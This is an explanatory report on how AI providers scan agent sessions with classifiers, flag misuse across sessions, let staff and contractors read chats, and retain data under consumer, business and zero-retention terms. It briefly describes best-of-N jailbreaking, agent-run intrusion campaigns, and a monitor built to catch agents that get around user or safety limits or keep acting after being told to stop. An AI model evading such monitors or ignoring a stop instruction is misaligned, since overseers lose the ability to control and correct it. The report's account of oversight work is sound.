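# What AI providers tell users about automated classifiers and human review of agent sessions

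## What happens to an agent session on the provider's servers?

AI providers monitor how people use their models. Software scores conversations for signs of fraud, hacking, planned violence and other breaches of the provider's rules, and employees or contractors read some of the conversations it flags. According to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* (2026), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot) and Anthropic (Claude) all have policies that allow people to read certain conversations. A user whose conversation is flagged may get a warning or lose their account, and in rare cases the provider tells the police. Providers monitor agent sessions in the same way, and these sessions produce much more material to check.

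### From chat to agent session

In a chat, a person types a message and a model on the provider's servers replies. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a folder of files. The user sets a task, and the model responds with a tool call, which is a short instruction such as "open this file". Software carries out the call and sends the result back to the model, which makes the next call, and so on until the model finishes or the user stops it. An agent session is one such run, including its prompts, outputs, tool calls, files and screenshots.

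Much of the material in a session is therefore not typed by the user. Web pages, source code and colleagues' e-mails come in as tool results, and screenshots come in too when the agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. The tools may run on the user's own laptop, but anything the model reads must first be sent to the provider's servers.

Sessions are also longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Checking these runs one action at a time can miss problems, because each step may look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

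In its data controls documentation for developers (undated, in a version later than 24 September 2026), OpenAI divides stored session data into abuse-monitoring logs and application state. Abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and metadata OpenAI derives from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, and for OpenAI's agents service it stays until the customer deletes it. Hosted containers, the temporary machines on which an agent runs code, lose their files when they expire. Outside services that the agent contacts keep data under their own policies.

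### Checks during the session and after it

In a hypothetical session, a system administrator at a small firm asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the firm's own web server.

The first check happens while the session runs. A safety classifier, an automated system that scores content or behaviour for signs of a violation or danger, checks the request or the reply and can intervene immediately. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (the copying of a model by training another on its outputs). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when one of these classifiers fires, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Our administrator's session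 may well be one of them. This check needs only the request, its context and a score, all of which the provider could in principle discard a moment later.

A second kind of check follows each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short hidden instruction after Claude's reply and has the model rate the conversation. In the administrator's session, the output states whether her request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the server still has the conversation in memory. The ratings do not block anything, and users do not see them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (30 October 2026).

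The provider next checks for patterns across sessions. A week later, the administrator asks in a new session which kinds of remote access can be detected by security software. This is an ordinary question for someone in her job, but OpenAI's own example of a suspicious pattern is nearly identical. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (August 2026) describes that example as one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

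Providers give several reasons for looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force from 9 June 2026, cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each attempt looks like a failed request, and only the series reveals the attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many small tasks that look harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) notes that the use of stolen credentials is harder still to detect, because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name and only the unusual traffic reveals them.

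Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign, disrupted by Anthropic, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Such attacks are a reason to look for misuse across requests, but software cannot compare today's session with last week's unless the provider has kept last week's. This need for storage is the main source of friction between providers and customers who want nothing kept.

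### How many flags are right?

A flag is a classifier's mark that a session needs a block, longer retention or a closer look. Some flags are clearly mistaken. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got a Fable 5 user moved to the weaker model in June 2026. Anthropic corrected the error within days. By August, it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

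Better classifiers do not remove the problem, as simple arithmetic shows. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 1 million sessions, of which 100 break the rules. Its classifier catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other sessions.

| Invented example | Violating sessions | Other sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| With a flag | 99 | about 5,000 | about 5,100 |
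| Without a flag | 1 | about 994,900 | about 994,900 |

Of roughly 5,100 flags, 99 are correct, or about 2%. If staff opened every flagged session, about 98 of every 100 they read would belong to people who had broken no rule. The classifier is excellent by ordinary standards, but violations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the other sessions produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching the one violation it missed would add one correct flag, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise the share of correct flags to about 17%. If one session in a hundred contained a violation, instead of one in ten thousand, about two-thirds of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

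Real figures loosely fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented example, those rates would produce about 10,000 flags, of which 78 would be correct. This calculation understates how useful self-assessment is, because reviewers can use the priority score to start with the worst cases and leave many others unread. But the rates were measured against another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, so the calculation is also too favorable.

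The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (September 2026) reports how many flagged transcripts people read after a search of contractors' conversations for harmful biological content. The software marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not customers, so the counts don't give an error rate for the public. Anthropic could also set aside most of the flagged transcripts without reading them because it knew who had sent the messages, and a provider usually knows far less about its subscribers.

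### Review, enforcement and referral

In safety review, a person reads a flagged session to decide whether someone broke the rules or is in danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) says that trained staff assess the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. A reviewer who opens the administrator's case may therefore see much more than the message that triggered the classifier. For the business accounts covered by its June policy, Anthropic says that its personnel cannot read stored conversations by default, that a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as a flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. This log of reviewers' access is the only new kind of data at this stage that protects the user.

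Human review intrudes on innocent users, but it also clears them. Anthropic writes that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and removing false positives. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft warns Azure business customers that detection may be less accurate without human review. The administrator should benefit from review, because a reviewer who notices that the server belongs to her employer can close the case. A provider that acted on flags alone would read fewer private sessions but, by the arithmetic above, could punish many more people by mistake.

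Most outcomes are mild. OpenAI tells individual users on a help page that it will typically warn them or block the reply, may stop them from sharing the chat, and bans accounts only in a very limited set of circumstances. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (updated 4 May 2026) lists actions ranging from warnings to termination of access, and users can appeal. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, so it must keep some information to recognise them. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that flags can also lead it to adjust a model's training or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

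Referral is when a provider itself decides to report a user to the police, rather than answering a legal demand for data. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Notifying law enforcement sends material from the session outside the company.

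People also read sessions for quality review, in which they rate answers and look for mistakes so that the provider can improve the model, whether or not a classifier flagged anything. Users easily confuse this with safety review, but the privacy settings affect only quality review. Tom's Guide notes that ChatGPT's Temporary Chats aren't used for training, but OpenAI may still review them for abuse. Retention can also differ sharply. Gemini chats that human reviewers have seen can remain in Google's systems for up to three years, even after the user deletes them.

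### Watching the user and watching the model

Misuse monitoring looks for wrongdoing by the person who gives the instructions. With agents, providers have added misbehaviour monitoring, which looks for actions by the model that its user did not want or authorise. Anthropic's September post names both "misuse and autonomous misbehavior" as risks of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop.

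In July, OpenAI described such a monitor for a model that only its own staff could use. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or the safety system. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI was testing its own system on a few known failures, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in public use.

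Here the alert goes to the user because the user has an interest in stopping the agent. In misuse monitoring, it goes to the provider, and the user may never hear of it. Both kinds of monitoring need the same transcript, which may not show whether the user or the model is responsible. If the administrator's agent starts probing another company's server, she may have asked for it in an earlier session, or the model may have done it unprompted. A reviewer has to read her instructions to find out, even if the review was meant to check only the model's behavior.

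### The kinds of account

What a provider stores, and who may read it, depends heavily on how the user reaches the model.

| Kind of account | Examples | What the provider stores |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro; Claude Free, Pro and Max | Saved conversations; at OpenAI, deletion within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions |
| Business | ChatGPT Enterprise, Business and Edu; Claude Enterprise | Conversations, at OpenAI for a period that qualifying organisations can set |
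| Developer access | The OpenAI API; the Claude API, direct or through a cloud company | At OpenAI, abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and application state for some features |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Eligible business customers, by agreement with the provider | No prompts or outputs after processing, with exceptions |

Developers access the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests directly. Many products that carry another company's brand use a provider's API, and their users may not know which provider handles their words, or on what terms. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists zero data retention (ZDR) as an option for the API. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumers never had this option.

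Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows providers to keep some data. OpenAI scans images and files on arrival for child sexual abuse material, including the screenshots that an agent sends while operating a computer, and keeps suspect images for manual review even under ZDR. Its agents service is not eligible for ZDR, so a ZDR customer who uses that service may still leave stored data behind. In 2026, Anthropic first required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, then announced a form of customer-held monitoring after customers objected. Anthropic's software scans logs that the customer stores or encrypts, and Anthropic's staff cannot read them. Flags go to the customer's security team, so if the administrator's employer signs up, a colleague may read her session.

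## What do consumer terms and help pages say about scanning and human review?

Suppose the system administrator from the earlier example also has personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts. No employer has negotiated terms for her, so she has only what the providers publish. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, covers monitoring in general terms, and the help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* explains who may read chats. For Claude, she would need Anthropic's privacy policy and several help pages, including *How long do you store my data?* The table compares the two companies' answers and shows what kind of document each answer comes from.

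| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does software scan everything? | Privacy policy: OpenAI monitors "any Content" to prevent misuse | Help page: automated systems flag chats and coding sessions |
| When may a person read a chat? | Help page: to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or improve models | Help pages: to enforce the rules, after feedback from the user, or to improve models if the user allows training |
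| Who may read it? | Help page: authorised staff and "trusted service providers" | Help pages: "designated members" of the safety team; "a small number of personnel" for training |
| How long does the provider keep flagged content? | Privacy policy: no fixed period | Help page: up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 |
| Does a training opt-out stop review? | Help page: only review meant to improve models | Privacy policy: not for flagged chats, which Anthropic also uses to improve its models |
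| Does deleting a chat remove it? | Help page: within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and chats kept for security or legal reasons | Help page: within 30 days, but Anthropic may keep chats longer for the law, disputes or rule violations |
| Date of the text | Privacy policy, 10 September 2026; help page, 2 December 2026 | Privacy policy, 8 July 2026; retention page, 10 July 2026; other help pages undated |

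### Scanning

OpenAI's privacy policy mentions scanning only briefly. It lists preventing misuse "by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the purposes for which OpenAI uses personal data. The policy defines content broadly, including prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services, so if a user links a mailbox to an agent, OpenAI may monitor the mail the agent reads. The wording allows OpenAI to check every message, but OpenAI does not state there whether or how it does so.

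OpenAI lists its methods on a separate web page about content moderation, dated 4 May 2026. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, so it can learn of a chat that no classifier has flagged.

Anthropic tells consumers about scanning on its retention page, where it explains how long it keeps a chat or session that its "automated trust and safety systems" have flagged. The same retention periods apply to Claude Code when used from a consumer account.

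### Who reads

OpenAI's help page is much more explicit about human review. A limited number of authorised staff and service providers may open content for the four reasons in the table. OpenAI logs each access and requires privacy training beforehand. The page lists investigating abuse (safety review) and improving models (quality review) in the same sentence, but the words "unless you have opted out" apply only to improving models. OpenAI also advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

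On this page, OpenAI says it may send selected portions of content to "trusted service providers" for "data annotation and safety purposes". It doesn't use the word "contractor", and "trusted service providers" also covers the companies that store its data. Annotation is the industry's word for having people label or rate examples, so readers who know the term will understand that outside workers may read chats, but many consumers won't know it.

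Anthropic tells consumers on a help page that its employees cannot open conversations by default. It makes exceptions for feedback that the user agrees to share and for enforcement of its usage policy, where only designated members of its Trust & Safety team have access. On a separate help page about quality review, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic says that if users allow training, it separates their data from their user IDs before any review and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive details.

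Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026) quotes a blunter line from Google's Gemini Privacy Hub: "humans may review some saved chats". The article also finds that Perplexity, an AI search company, neither confirms nor denies human access in its privacy notice. Meta acknowledged human review in a statement to Fortune (2025), which reaches only the users who happen to read the magazine. A spokesperson said that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information, in line with its privacy policy and AI terms.

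### How long flagged chats last

Anthropic starts its two-year and seven-year periods when its software flags a session, without waiting for a reviewer to agree. The retention page contains no promise to delete a session early if a reviewer clears it. Since most flags may be false, many of the sessions kept for up to two years may belong to people who broke no rule. The scores can outlast the text by five years, so if Anthropic judged an account by a six-year-old score, neither the company nor the user could check it against the conversation. The periods are not firm limits either, because Anthropic reserves the right "in all cases" to keep chats for as long as it needs them to combat violations.

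OpenAI publishes no comparable retention period for consumers. Instead, it lists factors it considers, such as the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from disclosure. Its privacy policy allows it to keep banned content, or the data of a banned account, to protect its services from further abuse. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps a chat that software flagged and a reviewer then cleared. It normally deletes Temporary Chats within 30 days but can keep them longer for safety or legal reasons.

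Google may keep reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, so a harmless chat that a reviewer rated can be kept longer than a Claude chat that Anthropic's software flagged as dangerous.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, in the version of 4 November 2026, it is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Switching it off ends most quality review of new chats, but several exceptions remain:

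- If the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.
- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting for additional material from the user's coding environment. The ChatGPT setting doesn't change it.
- In Daybreak sessions, which give approved users more help with sensitive security work, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even when the setting is off.

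If the administrator did her server testing in a Daybreak session on her personal account, her opt-out would not apply to that session. OpenAI says it uses these sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. This is sensible, since the sessions probably contain its best examples of legitimate security work, but they may also contain details of unfixed weaknesses in somebody's systems.

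The two companies also treat old chats differently. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of 16 August 2026, promises that "new conversations" will not be used after a user opts out. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* (2026) reports that contractors may still review conversations from before the opt-out. Deleting those conversations helps only if OpenAI has not already made de-identified copies. Anthropic's promise covers both old and new chats, but the company cannot remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress. While the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years.

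Anthropic's opt-out has a large exception for flagged chats. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic will use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". It will also use anything the user has reported to it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes this clause from the privacy policy and reports that it appears in both the January version and the one that took effect on 8 July 2026.

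Anthropic's exception for flagged chats is older than its opt-out. Under its June 2024 policy, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless its systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic reversed this default in a policy due to take effect on 25 September 2025. The new policy allowed Anthropic to train on chats unless the user objected, and to train on flagged chats even if the user did object.

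These chats are useful to a safety team because difficult cases, including a classifier's own mistakes, help improve it, and because people planning an attack would be especially likely to opt out. But the exception most affects users whose work resembles misuse. A biologist or security tester may opt out because her work is confidential, yet that work also makes her chats more likely to be flagged. Separating a flagged chat from the user's ID gives her only partial protection, because Anthropic can reconnect them to enforce its rules. An older, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* stated this directly, and ConductAtlas lists the same power in its analysis of a later version.

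### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation into quality review at OpenAI. Cox used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts and, in some cases, whole conversations. OpenAI's internal name for the work was Project Lily. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time.

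The contractors, called prompt reviewers, were improving ChatGPT's style and behaviour. International Business Times reports that a reviewer reads a conversation, summarises what the user wanted, then criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. OpenAI wanted less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language, and it wanted ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as a person. For example, according to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to...". Reviewers flagged obvious factual errors but did not otherwise grade accuracy, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that other teams do. They were also not checking for dangerous users, so a chat did not have to be flagged for them to see it.

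A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruited some of the reviewers, and Mercor, an AI-training company, handled their pay. One reviewer said the work paid more than $50 an hour and was repetitive, with guidelines that changed often and sometimes contradicted each other.

Reviewers did not see usernames, but above each prompt they could see a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use of ChatGPT. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the summary sometimes showed where the person might live. A reviewer may need this background to judge a personalised reply. But a reviewer assigned one conversation could also learn about others from it, and several harmless facts could together identify a person whose name OpenAI had removed.

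OpenAI used a model called Privacy Filter to remove names, addresses, e-mail addresses and phone numbers before the reviewers saw a chat. OpenAI (2025) claimed in an August document that the filter could distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, and that it had better precision than the industry's leading tools. In the technical sense, precision is the share of removed items that really were personal. Recall, the share of personal items that a filter catches, is the figure that matters to a user. A filter that removed 90 of 100 personal details and nothing else would have perfect precision but still expose the other 10.

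According to International Business Times, OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss uncommon identifying information and content whose personal significance depends on context, particularly in short conversations. This is plausible, because a remark about being the only vet on a small island identifies someone without containing anything recognisable by its form, such as a phone number, and a short chat gives the filter fewer clues. Even a filter that caught every identifying detail would leave the substance of the conversation, such as an illness or a failing marriage, for the reviewer to read.

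404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but afterwards it pointed to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". The same phrase appears in the help page of 2 December, which is probably the page OpenAI meant.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve Claude, for users who have switched on the "Help improve our AI models" setting. The setting may well be on for people who never made a deliberate choice, because since the 2025 change Anthropic's policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, has let the company train on chats "unless you opt out". International Business Times contrasts Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's on the assumption that Anthropic's users have opted in, which the policy makes doubtful.

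### What the policy permitted and what users understood

OpenAI had published a permission that covers Project Lily. Its help page allows service providers to read content to improve models unless the user has opted out, and it warned users against entering anything they would not want reviewed. Tom's Hardware checked that the notice was at least two years old when the story appeared, so OpenAI did not write it in response to the investigation. On the published evidence, the strongest complaint about the wording concerns scale. OpenAI promises that a "limited number" of people have access and that it shares the "minimum amount" of content. Hundreds of contractors are a small number compared with 900 million users, but few readers of that promise would imagine hundreds of people reading whole conversations.

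OpenAI's placement of the notice may have kept users from understanding the permission. A user deciding whether to leave the training setting on would most naturally read the pages about training. In August, a month before the story, OpenAI's page on model improvement had a section headed "What the process looks like", which mentioned that OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training data, but not that people read chats. The privacy policy doesn't make this clear either. It says that service providers will "access, process, or store" personal data on OpenAI's instructions, which could refer to a data centre or to a person rating chats.

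OpenAI's statements about reviewers could also mislead. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's website discusses human review mainly in connection with rule violations and safety concerns. A careful reader could conclude that nobody would read her chats as long as she broke no rules. That is roughly true of safety review, but quality review can include chats that break no rules.

OpenAI's public statements encouraged people to think of their chats as private. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million "private ChatGPT conversations" and said it treated such data as among the most sensitive in a person's digital life. OpenAI could consistently object to giving chats to an opponent in a lawsuit while giving them to contractors bound by confidentiality. But a user who read the post would have had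 little reason to expect contractors to see their chats.

There is little direct evidence of what users believed. In a number of the conversations, the user asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret, which suggests that they did not expect a human reader. But the reports give no count, and some of those users may have asked because they were worried about who could see the chat. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations, though this is one worker's opinion.

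A clearer notice is easy to write. Constantin reports that Gemini carries a line about human review, and Google's wording is six words long. After the story, OpenAI changed its help page on opting out, but Tom's Hardware found no mention of human readers in the new text, and the 4 November version has none either. OpenAI's main consumer privacy page on 26 November, ten weeks after the investigation, was *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*. It told users "you control your data" and described how the company removes personal identifiers from training sets, but did not mention that people may read their chats.

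## What are business customers told, and how did their objections change the rules?

Business customers get more precise documents than consumers do. If the administrator's employer builds software on Claude, its developers can consult Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which gives the storage terms of each developer feature in its version of 25 November 2026. Large employers can also negotiate. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule in June 2026 and softened it within three months because such customers objected.

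### What zero data retention covers

With an ordinary developer account, the employer should expect Anthropic to keep its text for about a month, as OpenAI does in its abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic's wording is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it does not keep prompts and outputs by default, but it labels the setting that takes a workspace out of zero data retention (ZDR) "Standard data retention (30-day retention)".

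To get ZDR, a company has to ask Anthropic's sales team, which enables it separately for each organisation. The promise has several exceptions:

- Some features need storage to work. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, batch jobs for 29 days, and data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Sessions in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, stay until the customer deletes them.
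- ZDR does not extend to the developer console, Claude for Excel or the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans.
- If the customer has switched on metrics logging in Claude Code, Anthropic may keep usage statistics.
- If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It may also keep data when the law requires it.

The most serious exception is for flagged sessions. Anthropic can keep these for up to two years, which is also its usual limit for a consumer's flagged chats. If a classifier flags the administrator's harmless server test, ZDR may protect the session no better than a personal account would.

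OpenAI's exception is narrower. The company says its staff cannot review zero data retention (ZDR) content, except for suspected child sexual abuse images, which the law requires it to report. Its software still checks every ZDR request, and the company receives a signal showing the type of activity. ZDR customers have therefore always had their requests monitored.

A customer can also lose ZDR protection without noticing. Anthropic doesn't stop a ZDR customer from using a feature that stores data, and treats the request as the customer's choice. A developer who uploads a file can therefore lose, for that file, the protection that the company's lawyers negotiated. For organisations that have set up their accounts for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Anthropic rejects most such requests with an error message. The list of features eligible for ZDR also changes. In June, Anthropic warned that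 prompt caching, which saves repeated text to speed up later requests, might override ZDR, but the November documentation marks it as eligible because the cached data stays in memory.

These gaps affect agents more than chatbots, because agents often depend on stored files, code containers and long sessions. Companies without ZDR may also have a much longer record through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets an employer retrieve records of its staff's activity. Transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, in Claude Code or in the office agent Cowork, stay in that system for six years by default. That is about 70 times as long as the period customers objected to in June, but the record is for the employer's own use.

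### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider that already stores their data. The product they buy then determines who the processor is, meaning the party that handles personal data on the customer's instructions. The table combines Anthropic's November documentation with the 23 October 2026 version of its instructions for the 30-day rule.

| How the customer buys Claude | Processor | Where the 30 days of data stay |
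|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | In Google's cloud |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same policy as direct purchase |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic gives no location; the customer sets retention for each Azure subscription |

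Amazon Web Services (AWS) appears twice with different answers, so a customer who knows only that it uses "Claude on Amazon" doesn't know who holds its data and may not know who can read it. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement, Bedrock customers who use that model must accept retention for up to 30 days and human review by Amazon's staff. AWS does not share the data with Anthropic, so buying through Bedrock changes which company's employees may read a session.

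### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and classed both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as it stood that day, defined these as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and create more risk if someone misuses them. Their prompts and outputs had to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, and Anthropic withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) for them wherever they were available. Older models stayed under their existing terms.

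Anthropic's main reason for retaining data was the need to detect attacks spread over many requests, and it later published an example of one. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But the case doesn't show that a provider needs 30 days of data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time" and didn't defend 30 days specifically.

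Anthropic told the affected customers about the rule more directly than it or OpenAI tells consumers about human review. A ZDR customer that sends a request to Fable 5 gets an error message explaining that it must first enable retention. After accepting the terms in a dialog box, the customer can enable retention for a single workspace and leave its others under ZDR. On Microsoft's cloud, the customer needs a separate subscription.

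This rule included the approved reviewers and tamper-proof access log described earlier. The log protects customers only if Anthropic checks it honestly or lets them see it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own encryption keys and "access transparency audit logs", which presumably show them when its staff open their data. Other customers have to trust Anthropic's internal controls. In July, Anthropic also referred readers to a technical white paper on threats to the retained data and the protections around it, but the October version of the page no longer mentions the paper.

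The launch on Bedrock was confusing. AWS's general Bedrock page promises that AWS never shares inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. Yet InfoQ (2026) reports that in June some teams enabled a Bedrock setting called "provider_data_share" for the new models. The name suggests that data went to Anthropic, although by July Anthropic was telling customers that retained data on Bedrock stayed with AWS. On 12 June, three days after launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US export-control directive. Some companies may therefore have weakened their privacy settings for models they could use only briefly. InfoQ advised teams that had enabled the setting for a whole account to take steps to restore zero retention.

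### What customers objected to

Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that customers complained on social media. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the requirement had prevented financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. Willing does not say when Microsoft did this or which staff it affected. If the report is right, Microsoft limited its employees' use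 of Fable 5 even though it sold access to the model through its own cloud.

Willing says the problem is that the storage would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is probably too strong, because the GDPR doesn't generally forbid a supplier to keep data for 30 days. Anthropic gives a more practical account. A company that lets a new vendor store its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

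Many of these companies already watch their own staff for insider threats, and they told Anthropic that they wanted help monitoring agents. According to Help Net Security, they accepted the review itself but objected to who did it. They wanted their own trained and cleared employees to read the flagged sessions.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and from customers it chose to quote. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the US banks that regulators class as systemically important. Help Net Security rightly describes the feedback as coming from a self-selected group of large buyers. A small firm like the administrator's could have had the same objections but had no comparable place in the discussions.

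### How the rule changed

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI said it designed the system so it could keep offering ZDR. It also said that customers had been required to let the provider retain sensitive content in order to use some recent models, apparently a reference to Anthropic.

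Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the monitoring data in a cloud account that the customer controls. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic had started work on the design before OpenAI's preview, though the dates make this look like a reply. Help Net Security reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months working on it with Anthropic. OpenAI's preview may still have affected the decision to restore ZDR immediately, since Anthropic's customers could now point to a rival that had never withdrawn it. The only reason Anthropic gave for the interim offer was to make the transition smooth.

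Willing's headline overstates the announcement. Anthropic restored ZDR only on its Fable models, not on Mythos, and only for customers it considered eligible. Companies apply through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing it does not guarantee access. The November documentation still requires 30-day retention for six Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the interim offer gives eligible Bedrock customers ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days to scan it for abuse.

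The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out its own system and publish a technical white paper in September, but it appears to have announced neither. It was already testing the system with some customers and may have privately extended it to more. Without the paper, outsiders have little more than the August preview to judge the system by.

### Who holds the logs and who reads them

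Both systems are forms of customer-held monitoring, but they differ in where the logs sit and what each side receives.

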